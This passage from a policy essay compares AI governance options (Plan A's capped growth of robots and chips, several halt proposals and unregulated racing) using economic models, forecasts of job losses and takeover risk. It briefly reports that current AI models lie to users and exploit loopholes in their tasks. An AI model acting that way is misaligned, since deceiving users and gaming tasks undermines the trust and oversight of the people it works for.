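Each side also has reasons to fear the deal's terms. China might object to its smaller share, but Davidson worries that China would gain too much, since it would nearly catch up in compute, learn the best algorithms, and keep its industrial strength. If the deal then collapsed without both sides' hardware being destroyed, he thinks China could win the race, which would probably lead to a single global dictator. He still believes the plan lowers the risk of an AI takeover by more than it raises this danger.

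These disputes strengthen the case for negotiating robot limits after the main deal. The reviewer who proposed this argues that robots could do little to rebuild chip plants at first, so a cap becomes important only as their numbers grow. He is unsure whether an international cap is worth pursuing, and thinks it might be redundant if countries could reliably destroy or disable robots after the deal collapsed. Davidson's doubts about destruction suggest that a cap is worth pursuing, since it would still help if nobody carried out the threat.

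However, if robots quadrupled every year, delaying the cap by two years would mean starting it with 16 times as many. Governments that expected their limits to depend on existing numbers would also build as many robots as they could beforehand, much as navies built cruisers before 1930. The main deal could reduce this problem by fixing the baseline date for counting robots and requiring countries to report their production from the start. Negotiators would then have several years of figures, and countries would get no extra permits for robots built in a last-minute rush.

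## Is capped growth better than free growth or a full halt?

A cap that lets robots and chips quadruple every year would still permit faster industrial growth than any country has achieved. Governments could instead leave industry free to grow or stop AI progress altogether. Kokotajlo defends the cap. He told Semafor that people can benefit from the growth only if they avoid its risks. The table compares the options, mainly using Plan A's forecasts, which many economists dispute.

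| | Free growth | Capped growth | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Fastest growth, unless there is a catastrophe | More than 80% a year from 2033 | Slower gains, mostly from existing AI |
| Safety | Superintelligence in 2030 | Superintelligence in 2040, after years of research on expert-level AI | Superintelligence postponed, perhaps for decades |
| Power | A few companies or one government | Dozens of companies, with governments setting the limits | AI companies gain less, but governments oversee most AI chips |
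| Time to adapt | Months | About a decade | Years or decades |
| Stability | A race with no agreement | About an even chance that the deal fails or weakens by 2040 | Perhaps a less stable deal, but less hardware for a race if it fails |

### What a fourfold cap would give up

A cap on growth can leave industry many times smaller at a given date while delaying it by a fairly short time. Suppose that industry could grow eightfold a year without a cap and fourfold with one. After five years, the uncapped industry would be 32 times as large as the capped one. The capped industry would have grown 1,024-fold by then, which would take three years and four months without the cap, so the delay would be 20 months.

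Growth would probably start more slowly and then accelerate. The next table uses the earlier example, in which the number of robots initially takes a year to double and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings.

| Robots compared with the start | No limit | Fourfold cap | Cap of one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 64 times | 4.5 years | 4.5 years | 6 years |
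| 512 times | 5.3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
| 4,096 times | 5.6 years | 7.5 years | 12 years |

In this example, the fourfold cap has no effect until there are 64 times as many robots as at the start, or 320 million if the count begins with the world's 5 million industrial robots. The cap then delays the next stage, 2.6 billion robots, by nine months. A cap of one doubling a year delays that stage by almost four years.

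If Binder's model is right about growth with today's technology, a fourfold cap would barely slow industry as a whole at first. Plan A's permit price implies a larger loss. Companies would pay $200,000 for a permit only if a robot would earn them at least that much more than it cost, so each robot they went without would be a substantial loss. One reviewer who largely endorses Plan A expects the cap on robots to slow growth significantly. He also guesses that, under the weaker restrictions he thinks likely, the economy would grow by 30% to 60% a year instead of more than 80%. In many scenarios, the disagreement among forecasters about growth is therefore larger than the effect of a fourfold cap.

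### RAND's comparison of AI agents and AI tools

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), published by the research institute RAND, models a related choice in detail. It compares an economy that uses AI only as a tool for human workers with one in which AI agents can replace workers and copy themselves. In the model, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average.

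In simplified form, output in the model is

Y = K^0.35 × [A(L + ωN)]^0.65.

Y is yearly output, K is the stock of buildings and equipment, A is the level of technology, L is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of people whose work each agent can do. In the tool economy, N is zero, so the labour force grows only as fast as the population. In the agent economy, companies can add workers by buying computing hardware. AI speeds up research in both economies, but only agents can do research by themselves.

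Nobody knows the values of most of the model's AI parameters, so Sytsma varied them widely across 1,000 runs covering 2025 to 2045. Depending on the run, an agent could do the work of one to ten people, and the number of agents that a given amount of hardware could run varied a thousandfold. Growth averaged 5.8% a year with agents and 2.0% with tools, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap was 2.6 points, and in about 2% of runs the economy grew slightly faster with tools.

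By 2045, the agent economy is 3.6 times as large on average, but much of that difference comes from a few extreme runs. At the median growth rates of 4.6% and 2.0%, it would be only about 65% larger. The gains also depend on agents taking over almost all research. Agents add little to growth when they make up less than half of all researchers, but a great deal by 2045 when they make up more than 90%. Sytsma gives the advantage above 90% as more than 15 percentage points in one place, at least 25 in another and more than 30 in a third.

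The model assumes that AI is safe, that displaced workers cause no disruption, and that countries don't compete. It also includes no limit on robots or chips. Its average growth of 5.8% is far below the rates at which Plan A's cap would matter, partly because its economy invests only 20% to 30% of output in ordinary capital, while Binder's reinvests nearly everything. The 3.8 points are therefore a better guide to how much growth would be lost under a lasting ban on AI agents than under a fourfold cap.

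Sytsma's estimate for a delay is easier to apply to a cap. If agents could begin to multiply a year sooner, the gain would be about 60% of one year's GDP, with a range from 20% to 380%. A year's delay would cost roughly the same.

That cost can be compared with the value of preventing a catastrophe. At Sytsma's main discount rate of 8%, the future output of an economy that grows 2% a year is worth about 17 times its current yearly output (1/(0.08 − 0.02)). If a catastrophe would end all production, a year's delay would be worth its cost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 3.6 percentage points. According to Scher and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%. On that estimate, the year would have to remove more than a third of the danger. Kokotajlo thinks a takeover is more likely than not under current conditions, and on his estimate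 the year would have to remove only about 7% of the danger.

### What delay means for health and poverty

Lost output is a poor measure of harm to people who die waiting for a treatment. About 62 million people die each year. If unlimited growth led to medicines that prevented half of those deaths, a nine-month delay would result in about 23 million more deaths, or 0.3% of the world's population. With every life counted equally, the delay would still be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.3 percentage points.

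Delaying superintelligence by ten years could cause many more deaths. On the same assumption, 310 million people would die because of the delay, and it would have to lower the chance of extinction by almost four percentage points to offset those deaths. This calculation counts only people alive today, and including future generations would strengthen the case for delay.

The real loss would probably be smaller, because a cap on robots would not stop medical research. Clinical trials often take years, and more factories wouldn't shorten the wait to learn whether a treatment is safe over the long term. Plan A also allows AI to become as capable as the best human experts by 2035, so many medical advances could come before 2040. A halt at today's level of AI would give up more of these advances.

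Poverty depends as much on distribution as on growth. Around 800 million people live below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year. Lifting them all above it would cost less than 1% of today's world output. In Plan A's scenario, the American government's first payments abroad average $1,200 a year per adult, slightly more than the poverty line. Capped growth with those payments could therefore end most extreme poverty sooner than faster growth whose gains stayed in rich countries. Without payments, though, a cap would only make poor people wait longer for cheap goods.

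### What the extra time could achieve

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 without a deal and delays it to 2040 in Plan A. The most valuable part of those ten years may be the five after AI matches the best human experts, when researchers could study very capable systems, and get help from them, before anyone built a more dangerous one. Without a deal, the project expects this stage to last about two months.

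Neither Kokotajlo nor Lifland expects the extra time to make AI completely safe. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. Lifland's 72% chance of avoiding a takeover implies a 28% chance of one. Someone who accepted either figure could reasonably prefer a longer delay.

Nearly all the extra time comes from limits on training and AI research. The robot cap would help mainly by keeping a hidden or renewed race from drawing on a vast industrial base. The cap would give other institutions little time to adapt. If the number of robots quadrupled every year, it would grow 16-fold over a two-year Congress and 256-fold over a four-year presidential term. If it doubled every year, it would grow 4-fold and 16-fold over the same periods.

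Seb Krier of Google DeepMind thinks trial and error works better than a comprehensive plan, except for a few risks such as engineered diseases. He argues that people learn about a technology by developing it, and that safety research would be far worse off if companies had stopped at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, which quotes him, agrees about GPT-2 but argues that Plan A would allow ten years of trial and error, while a race would allow a few months at most.

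Krier's example is a better argument against an early halt than against a cap, because researchers need capable systems to study and would still have them under Plan A. But his broader objection, that governments might choose badly which research to permit, applies to capped growth throughout the decade.

### Could the cap prevent a labour shock?

Fourfold growth is much too fast to protect most jobs. About 163 million Americans have jobs, and Plan A's ceiling for 2032 would allow 80 million robots. Even if each robot replaced one person, about half of all workers could lose their jobs. A robot that worked five times as many hours as a person, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, could replace more than one person.

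Suppose a government wanted robots to displace no more than 1% of workers a year, or about 1.6 million people. It could allow 1.6 million new robots a year if each replaced one worker, or about 330,000 if each replaced five. Under the plan, the United States would add 60 million robots in 2032. A cap that kept displacement within that 1% limit would therefore have to be about 40 to 180 times as strict as the plan's.

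Even a slow loss of jobs can do lasting damage. Economists estimate that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs between 1999 and 2011, about 200,000 a year. Many of the worst-hit places had not recovered a decade later. Robots could affect far more places at once, which would leave displaced workers fewer places to move to.

A cap in 2032 would also come too late for the employment shock that the reviewer expects around 2031. If the number of American robots quadrupled every year on the way to 80 million, there would already be 20 million at the end of 2031.

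Starting earlier at the same growth rate would not help much, because the growth rate is a larger problem than the starting date. American factories now have about 400,000 robots. If that number quadrupled every year from the end of 2026, it would pass 100 million by the end of 2030. If it doubled every year instead, it would be about 13 million at the end of 2031.

A robot cap would also not protect office workers, whom AI could replace without robots. Plan A's limits on compute might slow those losses, but the scenario lets companies keep running existing AI systems from the start. Success would probably bring job losses. The economists Trammell and Korinek review models in which machines can replace workers and reproduce themselves, and find that growth typically speeds up while labour's share of income falls.

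The citizens' dividend would therefore have to provide most of the protection for households, and it could start before any cap. A government could also slow the loss of particular jobs with licensing rules, or by requiring a person to be present, as many places do for self-driving vehicles. Such rules would be easier to change than an international ceiling if a job proved worth automating.

### Companies or governments in control

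The AI Futures Project's Plan A predicts that even if companies racing freely learned to control superintelligence, a tiny group or a single person might have the only superintelligent systems for some months. A fast industrial explosion would let that group use its lead in software to build factories and weapons before anyone else caught up.

Krier thinks the proposal gives too much weight to the risk from companies and too little to the risk from the state. He writes that governments enabled the worst past abuses more often than companies did, and he calls the permits "state-administered scarcity rents". A government that decides who may own robots could deny them to opponents, and one that monitors data centres could also monitor the people who use them.

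The Plan A team replies that an American president can already stop companies from selling a model abroad, or direct them under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government give priority to national needs. They argue that Plan A would make such decisions visible by publishing AI research and letting other countries inspect data centres. They also defend tradable permits as the least intrusive way to enforce a limit. A commenter answers that a president who uses the existing powers loses political support and may be blocked in court. If Plan A set up permanent permits and inspections, the commenter argues, a president could abuse them with much less resistance.

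Publishing research would limit companies' power more than governments', because companies would lose the secrets that keep them ahead, while officials would still set the caps. The officials' power would be less dangerous if courts could review each refusal of a permit and no single agency could change the total cap.

A halt would create fewer fortunes to fight over, but governments would still need detailed information about chips and research. Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create some new opportunities for authoritarian rule, but they believe it would create fewer than the current race does.

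### Three versions of a halt

**The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty**, by Scher and colleagues, is the strictest of the detailed proposals. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training another model on that scale. Companies could keep using existing models.

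The treaty would set such a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations, so the treaty would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence. Negotiators could change the thresholds later. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

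Scher and colleagues' main argument for a halt is that nobody knows how to give AI systems the right aims, and that a mistake with superintelligence could be impossible to correct. Developers can't yet reliably stop current models from lying to users or exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Scher and colleagues also argue that governments routinely act against dangers hundreds of times less likely than a 10% chance of extinction. They accept that a halt would give up useful technology, impose costs on industry and investors, and end the American lead. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

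**Anthony Aguirre's compute limits** would allow much larger models. Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, proposed in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) to cap training at 10²⁷ operations, 1,000 times the limit of Scher and colleagues. He would also cap running a model at 10²⁰ operations a second, which would take about 100,000 H100s if each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

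Aguirre would permit powerful tools but not systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act on their own. A tool could design a drug or control a machine while people stayed in charge of the larger task. His proposal is close to Sytsma's tool economy, so the 3.8-point gap gives some idea of the economic pressure to abandon the rule. A country that allowed agents could grow faster than one that followed the rule. A company could also turn a capable tool into an agent by letting it choose its own next steps.

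**Plan S** has no fixed length or compute threshold. The plan is for major countries to ban AI research until it is as taboo among computer scientists as human cloning is among biologists, and for progress to become at least ten times slower. Lifland's preferred version would halt progress for at least three to five years and then let it resume much more slowly than under Plan A. He thinks it would be much better than a race but worse than Plan A.

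None of the three halts directly caps robots. Robot-control models have usually been much smaller than the leading chatbots, so companies could probably train many of them even under the strictest limit. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's interview suggests that AI frozen at today's capabilities would still change the world as much as the internet did over 20 years. A halt would make a rapid industrial explosion much less likely, but a government that feared automated weapons factories would still have reason to count robots.

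### Would a halt last?

Plan A favors capped growth mainly because an international deal might not last. Lifland estimates a 35% to 40% chance that a slowdown or pause would fall apart or become much less effective within five years. If a halt failed after three years, researchers would have gained time but no better AI systems to study or use. Under Plan A, they might have learned more from better systems before the race resumed.

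Lifland also guesses that a halt would be less likely to last. Better AI could help governments verify promises, although he acknowledges that progress could also destabilize the deal. If he thought failure very unlikely, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S possibly better. Even then, he would want to build superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and covert projects would remain dangerous in the meantime.

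Combining his five-year estimate with the authors' 50% chance of failure by 2040 gives a rough idea of whether a long halt would survive. A 37.5% chance of failure in the first five years leaves a 62.5% chance of survival, which would drop to 50% by 2040 if the risk after those five years fell to about 4% a year. If the risk stayed at that level, a halt that had to last 30 years would have only a one-in-four chance of surviving. The estimate is rough because the 2040 figure is for Plan A and public support for a halt could change in either direction.

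Supporters of a halt reply that a simple rule is easier to keep. Under Plan A, regulators would have to decide repeatedly, for dozens of companies, whether the next AI system was safe, and one wrong decision could lead to catastrophe. A halt would mainly require them to find forbidden training. Lifland agrees that the first phase of Plan S would be simpler and harder to get wrong. A commenter on his argument also doubts that current AI can help much with the hardest safety research. If the commenter is right, the main advantage of continuing to build better systems would be small.

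In the LessWrong discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, one participant argues that recent political momentum favours Plan S, and calls handing control to AI in barely over a decade "indescribably abhorrent". Another replies that a ban on AI progress can't last for millennia, so countries would eventually have to choose between racing and cooperating. This reply is weaker against a halt of a few years, which would only need to last until researchers and governments were better prepared.

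The comparison with human cloning may also be too optimistic. Few people would profit from cloning, while a more capable AI system could be worth a fortune or help win a war. The reviewer of Plan A expects that slowing progress tenfold would require intrusive, AI-assisted surveillance, and that officials would struggle to distinguish forbidden research from ordinary computer science.

Concern about income could lead voters to support either Plan A or a halt. Plan A would pay them a growing dividend, and a halt would offer no comparable payment. But most of them would lose their jobs under Plan A, while many would keep theirs under a halt. A failed halt would also leave much less new hardware for a race than a failed Plan A. The case for Plan A over a halt therefore depends on whether better AI would help safety research enough to outweigh the danger of building and keeping so many more chips.

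### If AI does not transform industry soon

Sceptics doubt that any of these plans is necessary. The economist Tyler Cowen expects human bottlenecks to keep AI from raising yearly growth beyond about 2.5%, from about 2%, according to a summary of his talk in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After 20 years, the economy would be only about 10% larger than without AI. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, argues that Plan A's economics are weak even if its technical forecasts are right, and that this casts doubt on its recommended policies.

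Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who commented on drafts of Plan A, doubts that AI will improve or spread through the economy as fast as the scenario assumes. He doesn't expect progress on tasks that AI now does well to carry over so readily to everything else. Krier similarly objects that the plan moves too quickly from AI that can perform tasks to robots that are reliable, legal to use and able to replace nearly all workers. In a familiar cautionary example, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ them in large numbers.

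One of Plan A's authors replies that AI systems far more capable than people, working hundreds of times faster, would transform the economy despite old habits and rules. Another participant answers that someone can expect superintelligence and still think laws and customers' preference for human work would slow its effects. Radiology doesn't settle this dispute because the AI hospitals use can do only part of a radiologist's job.

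A slow start would also weaken the economic case for a cap. If the number of robots kept growing by about 9% a year, a fourfold limit would never restrict it. A cap on chips would be more likely to matter, because AI hardware is growing much faster. If the sceptics were right, that cap could raise the price of useful computing without preventing any catastrophe.

Zones would have drawbacks even if the robot cap never took effect. Companies with robots in ordinary factories might have to move, prove they qualified for an exemption, or avoid automating. A firm might then build its plant far from customers or keep using less efficient machines. Inspectors would also have to collect data on factories that posed no danger, and a future government could use those records for other purposes.

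Suppose zones and inspections cost 0.1% of American output a year, or about $30 billion. Five years would cost 0.5% of one year's output. By the same calculation as for the delay, that would be worth it if they lowered the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.03 percentage points. Basic monitoring therefore looks like cheap insurance, but rules that forced ordinary factories to move could cost many times more.

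Governments could reduce the cost by passing the rules in advance and applying the zones only if robot production passed a set threshold. Until then, large robot makers would only have to report their output. The threshold would have to be low and the response automatic, because production could multiply while governments debated.
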